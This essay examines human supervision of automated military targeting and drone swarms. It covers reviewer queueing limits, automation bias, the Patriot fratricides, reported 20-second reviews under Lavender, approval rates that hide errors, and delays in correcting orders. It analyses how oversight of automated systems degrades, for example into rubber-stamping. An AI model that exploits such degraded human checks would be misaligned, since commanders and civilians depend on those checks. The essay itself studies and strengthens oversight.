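*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in displays. A heat map of a swarm can reduce workload by leaving out individual robots, but operators often still need to see those robots to diagnose a fault.

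Their own experiments tested what happens when a swarm grows or shrinks. In each seven-second clip of between four and 24 simulated drones, one drone vanished, and 34 people had to report its colour and rate their workload. Workload tended to be higher when the swarm had just shrunk by two drones than when it had been the smaller size all along, and lower than expected when it had just grown by two. Changes of eight drones did not have these effects on workload, but people became less accurate after an increase of eight. The effects were modest and the clips very short, but the results are a reason to hand a colleague's aircraft to an officer a few at a time, and not to assume that an officer who has just lost two aircraft has spare attention.

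### The reviewer as a queue

Much of a supervisor's work is answering questions, such as whether an aircraft may strike a launcher 720 metres from a clinic. If a review takes two minutes on average, one officer can complete at most 30 an hour. Even 28 an hour can still be too many, because cases arrive at uneven intervals and some take longer than others.

Queueing theory gives the average delay between a case's arrival and the officer's decision. The simplest model assumes that cases arrive at random, review times vary randomly around the average, and the officer takes cases in order. The average delay in minutes is then 60 divided by the officer's spare capacity in cases per hour. If an officer can review 30 cases an hour and 24 arrive, the spare capacity is six and the average delay is ten minutes. If 28.5 arrive, the spare capacity is 1.5 and the average delay is 40 minutes.

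| Cases per hour | Share of time the officer is busy | Average time from arrival to decision | Decided within five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 71% |
| 21 | 70% | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 53% |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 39% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 28.5 | 95% | 40 minutes | 12% |

Delay grows so sharply near full load because an officer can't use idle time to work on cases that haven't arrived yet. Six quiet minutes at 10:00 don't help when six extra cases arrive together at 10:30. If cases arrive at 24 an hour, the officer needs about an hour to clear those six. At 28.5 an hour, clearing them takes four hours, and another cluster will probably arrive before then. Above 30 an hour, the backlog keeps growing.

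The last column matters most when the intervention window is short. This window is the time between the first visible sign of a problem and the last moment when its harm can be prevented. With a five-minute window, an officer who is busy 80% of the time will decide fewer than four cases in ten before it closes. After each decision, the correction still has to reach the machine and take effect.

Real delays could be shorter or longer than these. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average delay at 28.5 cases an hour would fall from 40 minutes to 21. But military cases tend to come in bursts, which lengthen delays, since one engagement can raise a dozen questions at once. AI agents that delegate to other agents may add to the problem. Richard and colleagues expect them to increase both the pace and the amount of activity, which leaves less time between a failure and its consequences.

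The model also assumes that the officer works just as well at 95% load as at 50%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. For this officer, 70% of the nominal 30 cases an hour is 21.

An overloaded officer may also hurry. At 28.5 cases an hour, an average of 19 are waiting or under review. If the officer sees this backlog and cuts each review to one minute, the average delay drops from 40 minutes to about two. A headquarters that tracks only delay would record this as an improvement. It should also record how long each review took and how often the officer said no.

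### Getting back into a problem after an interruption

An officer who switches from one aircraft to another has to work out where the new one is, what it is doing and what has happened since the last look. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation. Their software recorded when a person selected a drone and when the person sent it a solution, 82 seconds later on average. They could not measure reorientation separately because the person came to understand the situation at some point in between, without a mouse click to mark when. Cummings and Mitchell report that research on ground robots has had the same difficulty.

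There is no reliable figure for how long reorientation takes, but even a short interruption can cause long delays when the officer is already busy. If reorientation adds 20 seconds to each two-minute review, the officer's capacity falls from 30 cases an hour to just under 26. If 24 cases arrive each hour, the average time to a decision then rises from ten minutes to 35.

Some inexpensive changes could make interruptions less disruptive. Software can hold a routine question until the officer has finished the current case, and send later questions about an aircraft to the officer who already knows its situation. The list of recent changes on the commander's screen should help too. Urgent interruptions, such as the need to stop a strike, would still disrupt the officer's work.

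### Ten plans in eight seconds

US Air Force experiments show how quickly software can generate plans for people to review. In a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, developers build planning tools and operators compare them with human staff. In the second experiment, in 2025, people and AI tools planned strikes on a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

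Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as not accounting for the right sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as the people. Both can be true, because the people also made mistakes. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people in the third experiment took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were viable.

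That result is impressive, but it compares the best of seven teams' tools with human performance in general. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one of the algorithms made fewer errors than the people, so the others may not have. People entered the effects of weather by hand, so the 97% doesn't show how well the tools would handle live weather data. The series has continued in 2026, and Henley (2026) describes a two-week run with a crew led by a member of the Space Force.

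AI can plan much faster than a human staff, and the best tools also make fewer mistakes, but the volume of their output is difficult for a supervisor to review. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person spending two minutes on each solution would need 200 hours to review one company's output.

Nobody would read every plan, so in practice software has to rank them and an officer looks at the top few. Checking ten plans at two minutes each takes 20 minutes, longer than the human staff spent writing three. If 97% of plans are viable and errors are independent, a list of ten contains at least one bad plan about a quarter of the time. The Air Force puts the validity of one tool's plans at 70% before a simple fix, and at that rate a list of ten nearly always contains a bad one.

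An officer who checks only the best two or three plans will still finish much sooner than a staff that writes its own plans. But people who write a plan know why they rejected the alternatives. A reviewer has to reconstruct those reasons, and the two minutes may not be enough to do that.

### "From days into seconds"

Operation Epic Fury had more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, which allows a rough check of Stanley's claim that targeting timelines have shrunk "from days into seconds". If each review took two minutes, 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours of work. Two officers on duty for the full 24 hours could do that and be busy 69% of the time. If the targets arrived at random times, decisions would come an average of about four minutes after arrival.

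A two-minute review was therefore feasible even at that pace, but it doesn't fit within a timeline of seconds. Either that timeline covers only the software's work, such as matching a target with an aircraft, or people spent much less than two minutes on the final check. Staffs may also have reviewed many fixed targets before the campaign began, in which case the timeline doesn't show how carefully they reviewed them.

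Two minutes is hardly enough to compare an old record with new images and look for a website. At 30 minutes per target, the first day's list would have taken 500 hours, enough to keep 21 officers busy around the clock or 30 officers busy 69% of the time. Thirty officers is a lot for a targeting cell of 20, but not for a command of thousands. Careful review was therefore possible even with that many strikes, but the extra reviewers would cancel some of the savings in staff that make the software attractive.

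Stanley also reported that the number of users had quadrupled and daily "AI data consumption" had grown to eight times its earlier level. If both figures cover the same period, consumption per user has doubled. It is unclear how much of this data anyone reads.

### More reviewers

Adding a second officer is the most effective remedy in the queue model. At 28.5 cases an hour, the average time to a decision falls from 40 minutes to about two and a half minutes if both officers take cases from a single list. The delay falls by far more than half because one officer can keep working while the other is stuck on a long case.

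Dividing the work among several people makes it harder for any of them to see the overall picture. If an outdated database causes four bad proposals and each goes to a different officer, nobody sees enough of them to notice the pattern. When the two OFFSET commanders shared a swarm, they split the town into east and west. The commander whose workload the researchers measured was never overloaded, though network failures also left the swarm idle for part of that shift. Neither commander could see the orders the other was preparing until the other had sent them. Reviewers therefore need a shared record of rejected proposals and the reasons for rejecting them, and someone with time to read it.

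### Sorting by risk

Sorting cases by risk lets an officer spend more time on the difficult ones and less on the easy ones. Suppose 30 cases arrive in an hour and software marks six of them as high risk. If the officer spends four minutes on each of those six and 30 seconds on each of the other 24, the work takes 36 minutes. Spending two minutes on every case would take the full hour and give the riskiest cases half as much time.

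The weakness is that the software has to rate a target's risk before anyone has examined it closely. A sorting program that relied on the outdated target data for Minab would probably have marked the school as low risk and given it 30 seconds of review. Sorting programs should use information from outside the target record, such as the age of the last independent image, and assign more review when information is missing.

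Officers can also give a random sample of the low-risk cases a full review. This is a sound but slow way to check the sorting. With a sample of one in 20, the officer above would examine about 1.2 low-risk cases an hour and would need about 250 hours to reach the 300 error-free cases that put the error rate below about 1%.

Putting urgent cases first is another way to sort cases, but it doesn't reduce the total work. If a tenth of the 28.5 cases an hour are urgent, they take about four minutes on average, and the rest take 44 instead of 40. This works well if the other cases can wait. But an ordinary case can become urgent during those 44 minutes, for example when a vehicle starts driving towards a school, so the software has to keep updating the order.

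### Batch approval

In batch approval, an officer makes one decision about many cases. This clears the list quickly, but the officer no longer reviews each case separately. Approving 20 strikes in ten minutes works out at 30 seconds each. If each strike independently has a 1% chance of being a mistake, a batch of 20 has an 18% chance of containing at least one mistake.

Whether an officer can reasonably approve many cases at once depends on what the cases have in common. Rerouting 20 aircraft around the same storm is one decision, because the storm is the only fact that matters. Twenty buildings that the database lists as barracks each have different neighbours and a different history, and one may have become a school, even though the strikes on them look alike on a screen. An officer can reasonably approve the type of weapon for all 20 strikes at once, but somebody still has to check who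 is in each building.

The screen can make batches safer by listing how each case differs from the others, such as older images or a nearby clinic, and letting the officer remove one case without rejecting the rest. Automation bias is a particular danger with batches because a person who has found nothing wrong with the first 15 cases has little reason to expect a problem with the 16th.

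## Why supervisors miss errors they had time to catch

An officer can have plenty of time to check each case and still approve an error. Suppose an officer on a convoy escort checks the labels that software gives to approaching vessels. Ten vessels arrive each hour, which leaves six minutes for each, and the software labels 99% of them correctly. In a six-hour watch the officer checks 60 labels, and there is a 55% chance that all of them are correct. In that case, the officer spends hours checking carefully without finding an error, while other work, such as tomorrow's fuel plan, remains unfinished.

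So the officer starts to glance at the labels instead of studying the track and video behind each one. This saves time and does no harm for days. But the officer no longer learns which boats fish where and how they usually move, and gets less practice at telling a trawler from a fast launch. When the software eventually labels a launch as a fishing boat, the officer notices late, perhaps after the launch has been on the screen for ten minutes, and then has to work out what all the other vessels are doing before choosing a response.

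### The out-of-the-loop effect

People who monitor automation can lose awareness of the situation and recover more slowly when the automation fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop effect. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it with a navigation task in which an expert system, software that applies stored rules to recommend a choice, did some or all of the work and then failed. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it. If so, a supervisor can lose track of the situation even when all the information needed to understand it is on the screen.

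A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and co-workers combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when software does more of the work, from gathering information to choosing an action and carrying it out. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree and calculated how closely the ranking matched the results, on a scale from −1 to +1.

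| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

On average, more automation helped while it worked but hurt when it broke down, though results varied considerably between experiments. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The workload result just missed statistical significance.

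The trade-off was much sharper when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that included this shift, the correlations were +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for recovery. Not all six measured recovery, so the second figure rests on very few results. If it holds, it applies directly to targeting software. Maven is analysing information when it draws yellow boxes around possible targets, but it moves into the riskier task of choosing an action when it ranks aircraft to strike them.

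These experiments measured recovery from complete breakdowns, which are obvious. But when targeting software relies on an outdated record, it keeps producing high-confidence proposals, and the officer gets no signal to take over.

Researchers have since argued mostly over how far the result extends. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, accept that the meta-analysis's selection of experiments was reasonable, but doubt that such findings can predict how people perform in complex workplaces. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017), a co-author of the meta-analysis, defends the trade-off as a guide for designers. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Those with experts showed the same trade-off, but there were only three. Evidence from partly automated cars is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental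 Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found drivers looking away from the road much more often, while others did not.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead someone to follow bad advice, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. The opposite mistake is undue distrust, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

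Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how experience with AI affects reliance on it. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had seven or ten seconds and saw either some of the aircraft's features or none. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or switch.

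After receiving AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched their answers about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a modest background and fell to 16% among those with the most. When people were grouped only by familiarity, meaning how much they had read or heard about AI, the rate rose from 19% to 29% and then fell to 22%. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that they come to see its limits as they learn more.

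The pattern is plausible, but switching doesn't always indicate bias, because people also switch when they drop a wrong answer for a correct recommendation. The 16% therefore shows that the most knowledgeable people relied on the AI less, but not whether they relied on it well. Horowitz and Kahn see no reason to expect soldiers to do this task differently from the public. That seems doubtful for a crew that has trained on one system, because what the instructors said about that system may matter more than general knowledge of AI.

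Estimates of automation bias vary widely with the task. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted 60 to 80% of automated recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong. In an experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, students choosing between uncrewed vehicles accepted only about 27% of the wrong advice.

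### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer because its transponder had a fault its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

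A minute might have been enough, because the crew only had to wait. The British inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. It would be unfair to blame inattention, because waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real, and they had little to check the symbol against while their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. US Central Command found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

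There were more warnings before the second shootdown. In an article archived by the AI Incident Database, a reporter who was with Patriot units recalls screens showing missiles that did not exist, and a contractor's representative bursting into a command post and shouting "Don't shoot!"

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the second shootdown happened despite a new safeguard. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned about Patriot's automatic mode since 1992. After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before any shot. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor's seeker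 found no missile, locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and killed its pilot. The extra human step set off the launch because the officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure, and so didn't anticipate what the system would do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units did not share their radar pictures well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's way of operating was also a poor match for the war. Its procedures were largely automatic and its crews were trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, there were nine engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare misclassification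 was likely to happen at some point. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

The board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, so restricting it was risky. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so the order in effect removed Patriot from the fight. This undue distrust had no consequences because no more Iraqi missiles came.

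### Twenty seconds per target

Patriot crews had a minute at most, but reviewers in Gaza spent even less time on decisions that could have waited longer, according to Israeli intelligence officers. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, a system that marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets. JFJFP's *‘Lavender’*, a repost of the article, puts the number of people marked at up to 37,000. An extract in Longreads (2024) quotes an officer who said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The officer reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person was male.

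The Israeli military disputes this account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported its position that the system's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, the military said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that it also rejects "outright" the charge that its AI tools are part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people.

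The two accounts are partly compatible, since the military describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. The officers are anonymous, and a rule that analysts must examine each target doesn't show how long the analysts spent on each one. Records of how long each review took would help settle the question.

If the officers are right, lack of time does not fully explain the short reviews. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At two minutes each, it would take 1,233 hours, or about five days with ten officers on duty around the clock. An army with weeks to work through the list would have had time for the longer reviews. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue contributed.

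What the officers checked mattered at least as much as how long they took. +972 reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held across the whole list, 3,700 people would have been wrongly included. Confirming that a target was male would not reveal that the software had wrongly linked him to Hamas, even if the officer spent an hour on it.

### What a high approval rate can hide

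Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise as a system becomes more reliable, but also as approving becomes routine. The rate alone can't show which has happened. When officers approve nearly everything, the system is in effect making the decisions.

The table compares two invented headquarters, each of which reviews 1,000 proposals. In both, reviewers wrongly reject 1% of the good proposals.

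| | Good software, careful reviewers | Poor software, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Share of bad proposals caught | 90% | 20% |
| Proposals rejected | 28, of which 18 were bad | 29, of which 20 were bad |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Bad proposals approved | 2 | 80 |

One headquarters lets through forty times as many errors as the other, but a general who sees only their approval rates would think them equally good. Looking at the rejections wouldn't help much either, because about two-thirds of them are sound at both headquarters. The difference is entirely in the bad proposals that reviewers approved, which nobody is counting.

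### Ways to keep reviewers checking

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. Horowitz and Kahn's participants worked in this order, and kept their first answer in 77% of the rounds in which they received advice. This doesn't show that the order helps, because the advice often agreed with their first answer and no comparison group saw the advice first. But the method does produce a record of how often people and software disagree before either can influence the other. The "independent examinations" that the Israeli military requires would produce the same record if analysts had to write down their conclusion before seeing Lavender's. This takes longer than an ordinary review, so a headquarters might do it for a random one in ten cases.

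Reviewers can also keep doing part of the task themselves. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight simulation in which a computer found and identified the targets. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer did everything. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because the pilots still had an active role. Alternatively, reviewers can take over a whole task at intervals. The convoy officer, for example, could label every vessel by hand for one hour of each watch. The officer would then have to pick up the task again each time, which Ballas (1992) treated as a difficult design problem for pilots who share work with a computer. The change should therefore come at a quiet moment, not when the software runs into trouble.

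Hawley complains that the Army rotates Patriot operators to other jobs before they become proficient, which leaves crews even less able to judge whether the system is wrong.

A headquarters can plant known errors among the proposals. This makes errors less rare, and their rarity is why the convoy officer stopped looking. It also measures how many errors reviewers catch, which can't be seen from the approval rate. Out of 20 planted errors, the careful reviewers in the table would catch about 18 and the inattentive ones about four. The software must block a planted strike even if the reviewer approves it. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, since a reviewer who learns to spot a missing coordinate may still overlook an old photograph. Reviewers who expect planted errors may start rejecting good proposals, so the headquarters should count those rejections too.

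Richard and colleagues recommend measuring how often operators reject recommendations and recording why. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat go further and propose "narrative audits", in which commanders leave an accountable record of their reasoning. But if only a rejection requires an explanation, approving becomes the easier choice for a tired officer. Asking for one line, such as the date of the newest image the officer looked at, for approvals and rejections alike would avoid that.

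Training on failures is the remedy the military has tried most directly. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may have been accepting that the system can be wrong. However, training did not become much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests when events departed from the script. None of the 18 experiments in Onnasch and co-workers' meta-analysis let people experience failures during training, so the losses it found might be smaller for people trained that way. But the Patriot tests suggest that practising a few known failures is not enough to prepare a crew for a new one.

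### When checking makes decisions worse

Human supervisors make mistakes too. The crew of the Vincennes misread a climbing airliner as a diving fighter while their computer tracked it correctly. In the Air Force's planning experiments, fewer than half of the human plans were viable. A reviewer who is less accurate than the software may reject more good proposals than bad ones.

Wilson and colleagues discuss a survey of human-AI combinations by Vaccaro and co-workers, which found that adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better than people alone, but that the combination outperformed both when the AI was no better. Improving the software can therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one. If the good software in the table became so reliable that only one proposal in 1,000 was bad, the same careful reviewers would reject about 11 good proposals for every bad one they caught.

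Whether 11 wrongful rejections are too many depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Wrongly rejecting a strike on a warehouse may mean a day's delay, while wrongly approving one may kill the people inside, so 11 needless delays could be acceptable. But if a ship's crew wrongly overrules its defensive gun, the incoming missile hits the ship. Hawley has criticized Patriot, but he thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

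A check is most likely to improve accuracy when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. An officer who looks at the same database entry for longer will mostly repeat the software's conclusion. The Patriot crew needed a wider picture of the air traffic around them, and whoever reviewed the building in Minab needed the school's website.

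## Changing orders while the operation is running

After an officer catches an error, the machines carry on until the officer changes what they are doing. Suppose the forty aircraft are three hours into their search when an officer notices that they are striking the wrong vehicles. How much more harm they do depends on what the officer can change, how long the change takes to reach every aircraft, and whether the aircraft follow the new order.

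### What a commander can adjust

In a 2020 summary that Puscas quotes, the chair of UN talks on autonomous weapons wrote that commanders would limit a weapon's tasks, types of target, time-frame and area of movement in each attack. A commander with a working link can also change such limits during the attack. The table shows how this could work for the forty aircraft, with illustrative times.

| Setting | Possible change | When it takes effect | How to reverse it |
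|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Exclude the coast road | Strikes there stop in seconds; aircraft leave within minutes | Fly back and search the missed squares |
| Time limit | End authority to strike an hour early | Seconds | Send a message |
| Permitted targets | Exclude launchers without missiles | Seconds | Send a message, though the launchers may have gone |
| Priorities | Put following launchers before searching | Up to 13 minutes, while aircraft change position | Fly back |
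| Risk threshold | Raise the required score from 95% to 98% | Seconds | Send a message |
| Required approvals | Have a person approve every strike | Seconds, but a queue then forms | Send a message |
| Pause | Stop all strikes and keep flying | Seconds | Send a message |
| Recall | Bring the aircraft home | Up to 20 minutes | Refuel and fly back |
| Abort | Cancel the mission and all its tasks | Seconds for strikes, longer for the flight home | Issue a new order |

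Changes to software settings take seconds, while changes that require an aircraft to fly somewhere else take minutes. At 30 metres a second, an aircraft needs about 13 minutes to cross a search area 24 kilometres wide. These changes don't stop a weapon already in flight unless it can receive an order to break off.

A commander can quickly start requiring human approval for strikes but may not have enough staff to review the requests. If the aircraft propose two strikes a minute and each review takes two minutes, four officers would be busy all the time, and six would be busy 67% of the time.

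An action is reversible if the commander can undo it before it affects the outcome. Sending an aircraft south is reversible for a while, but it uses fuel, and a launcher may cross the squares the aircraft has left. A strike is irreversible. Holding fire can be too, because a launcher that escapes may hit the port. A pause is usually the safest correction for a commander who is unsure, but a launcher may escape during it.

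### One correction from start to finish

Suppose a convoy of thirty crane lorries drives down the coast road. The software gives them high scores from both directions, and the aircraft start striking two a minute. The images of the first wreck show a crane. The table shows the correction from the moment those images arrive.

| Step | What happens | Time | Strikes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | An officer notices the crane | 2 minutes | 4 |
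| Understand | The officer checks other images and finds that the whole convoy is the same | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 5 |
| Decide | The commander orders an end to strikes on the coast road | 1 minute | 2 |
| Transmit | The order reaches most of the aircraft | 10 seconds | 0.3 |
| Acknowledge | Aircraft repeat the order back, and software resends it to those that don't | 20 seconds | 0.7 |
| Comply | Aircraft break off, but weapons already released still hit | 1 minute | 2 |
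| Confirm | Another aircraft's camera shows that the strikes have stopped | 2 minutes | 0 |

The correction takes seven minutes to work, so at two strikes a minute the aircraft hit 14 more lorries. The commander finds out that it has worked two minutes later. An acknowledgement shows only that an aircraft received the message, and an aircraft could repeat the order back and still carry out an attack that its software had already planned. To confirm that the correction has worked, the commander needs camera footage or other evidence of what the aircraft did.

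Replacing the radio link with an instant one would prevent about a third of a strike, and halving the time the officer needs to understand the problem would prevent two and a half. Changing the order of the steps would prevent the most. If the officer on watch has the authority to pause strikes as soon as the crane appears, and takes 15 seconds to do so, the aircraft stop after three minutes and 45 seconds. They hit seven or eight more lorries instead of 14, and the officer can then study the images without time pressure.

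If the vehicles had been launchers after all, the pause would have given them a few extra minutes to fire. The commander should weigh that risk before the operation and tell the watch officers when they may pause, because consulting the commander during the operation would use up most of the time saved.

Two minutes to detect the error may be optimistic. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, problems that operators hadn't noticed waited 264 seconds on average. With that delay, the correction would take nine minutes and 24 seconds and allow almost 19 strikes. A commander can also limit the damage by slowing the pace of strikes in advance. At one strike a minute, a seven-minute correction allows seven strikes, whatever equipment the staff has.

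### How late feedback makes control worse

Commanders often correct the same thing more than once, and delayed information can then lead to new errors. Suppose the plan calls for 20 aircraft in the south but 28 are there. The commander orders eight of them north. A few minutes later the out-of-date display still shows 28, so the commander orders another eight north, which soon leaves only 12 in the south.

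A simple model describes this. The error is the number of aircraft in the south above the planned twenty, and the commander makes one correction at each step:

Next error = present error − k × error observed d steps ago

The number k is the strength of the correction. At k = 1, the commander moves all the excess aircraft shown on the display, and at k = 0.5, half of them. With no delay, the error dies away for any k between 0 and 2. A delay of one step lowers the upper limit to 1, and a delay of two steps lowers it to about 0.62. Above these limits, the swings between too many aircraft and too few keep growing.

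The table starts with eight aircraft too many. Negative numbers mean too few.

| k | Delay | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | One step | 8 | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | Two steps | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | −8 | −16 | −16 | −8 | 8 |
| 0.25 | Two steps | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

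When there is no delay, the correction works immediately. With a delay of one step, the same correction never lets the error settle, and with a delay of two steps, it makes the error grow steadily. A correction a quarter as strong works slowly but brings the error close to zero.

The model measures delay in steps, with one correction per step, so a commander can also reduce the delay by correcting less often. Suppose a correction takes seven minutes from observation to effect. A commander who corrects every seven minutes sees the result of each correction before making the next, so the delay is zero. Correcting every three and a half minutes gives a delay of one step, and correcting every two minutes and 20 seconds gives a delay of two. Correcting three times as often therefore reduces the strongest safe correction by more than two-thirds.

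The model's commander forgets every order already sent, whereas a real one can write down that eight aircraft are on their way north. The model also ignores the size of the force, so the third row would need 44 aircraft in the south one step after the table ends. It assumes that the delay never varies, that nothing else moves the aircraft, and that a later correction can reverse an overshoot. Nobody can undo a strike, so the model suits orders that change positions, priorities and thresholds. When aircraft are striking the wrong vehicles, the commander should stop them completely and at once.

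### When it pays to leave a swarm alone

Some robot swarms need time to settle after an order, and a second order that comes too soon disrupts them. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, tested for it by having 21 people steer 40 simulated robots around a field with 40 hidden targets. Each time a person ordered a new heading, every robot registered it with an error, often a large one, and then averaged its heading with its neighbours' until the headings matched.

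With no delay, people sent about 28 orders and found 19.9 targets on average. When messages took ten seconds each way, they sent about 18 orders and found 16.7 targets, although the swarm held together better. In a third version with the same delay, people could see where each robot would be by the time a new order could take effect. They found 18.9 targets on average, which was not significantly different from the result without delay.

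Walker and colleagues see considerable support for neglect benevolence in these results. There is good evidence that frequent orders break up this kind of swarm, but the people who waited longer found fewer targets because they were steering by old information. The finding about the predictive display is more useful to a commander, because the display accounts for earlier orders and the delay model does not.

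Tasks that isolate timing provide stronger evidence. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* formally defines neglect benevolence. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) describe earlier work in which sending a swarm to a new goal immediately did not always get it there soonest. In their own experiment, people learned to give the command close to the best time, and they did better when the display showed how closely the robots agreed.

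The forty aircraft get their tasks from planning software and don't copy their neighbours, so they may settle differently from aircraft that do. But a commander who changes the priorities again while aircraft are still moving to new positions could waste up to 13 minutes of flying. The screen could show how many aircraft have finished carrying out the last change, though an order to stop strikes should never wait for them to finish.

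How firmly a swarm obeys an order matters, as does when the order arrives. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated robots that search for the best site much as honeybees do. An operator who didn't know about traps around the best site kept drawing the robots towards it. The swarm lost at least 80% of its robots when the operator had strong influence, and at most 21% when the influence was weak. This is a reason to let aircraft weigh a suggested search area against what their own sensors detect, but every aircraft has to obey a ceasefire.

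Commanders also seem to do better when they change the task instead of steering the machines. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people who gave a swarm task-level commands performed better and reported less workload than people who steered it directly. They still wanted to be able to take over manually, for instance when the swarm split.

### When communications fail

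None of these corrections works if the link is down. Hepworth and colleagues list limited bandwidth, delay and unstable signals among the conditions that distinguish military robots from civilian ones. An aircraft that loses contact has only the last valid order it received, which the commander may have since changed.

Suppose aircraft 19 loses its link at 13:00, and at 13:05 the commander bans strikes on the coast road. The aircraft can't receive the ban, and under the original order's six-hour expiry it would keep its authority to strike until the end of the mission. A shorter expiry that headquarters keeps renewing is safer. If the authority lasts five minutes and headquarters renews it every minute, aircraft 19 stops striking by 13:05 at the latest. If all forty aircraft lost contact during the convoy attack, they could make at most about ten more strikes at their combined rate of two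 a minute.

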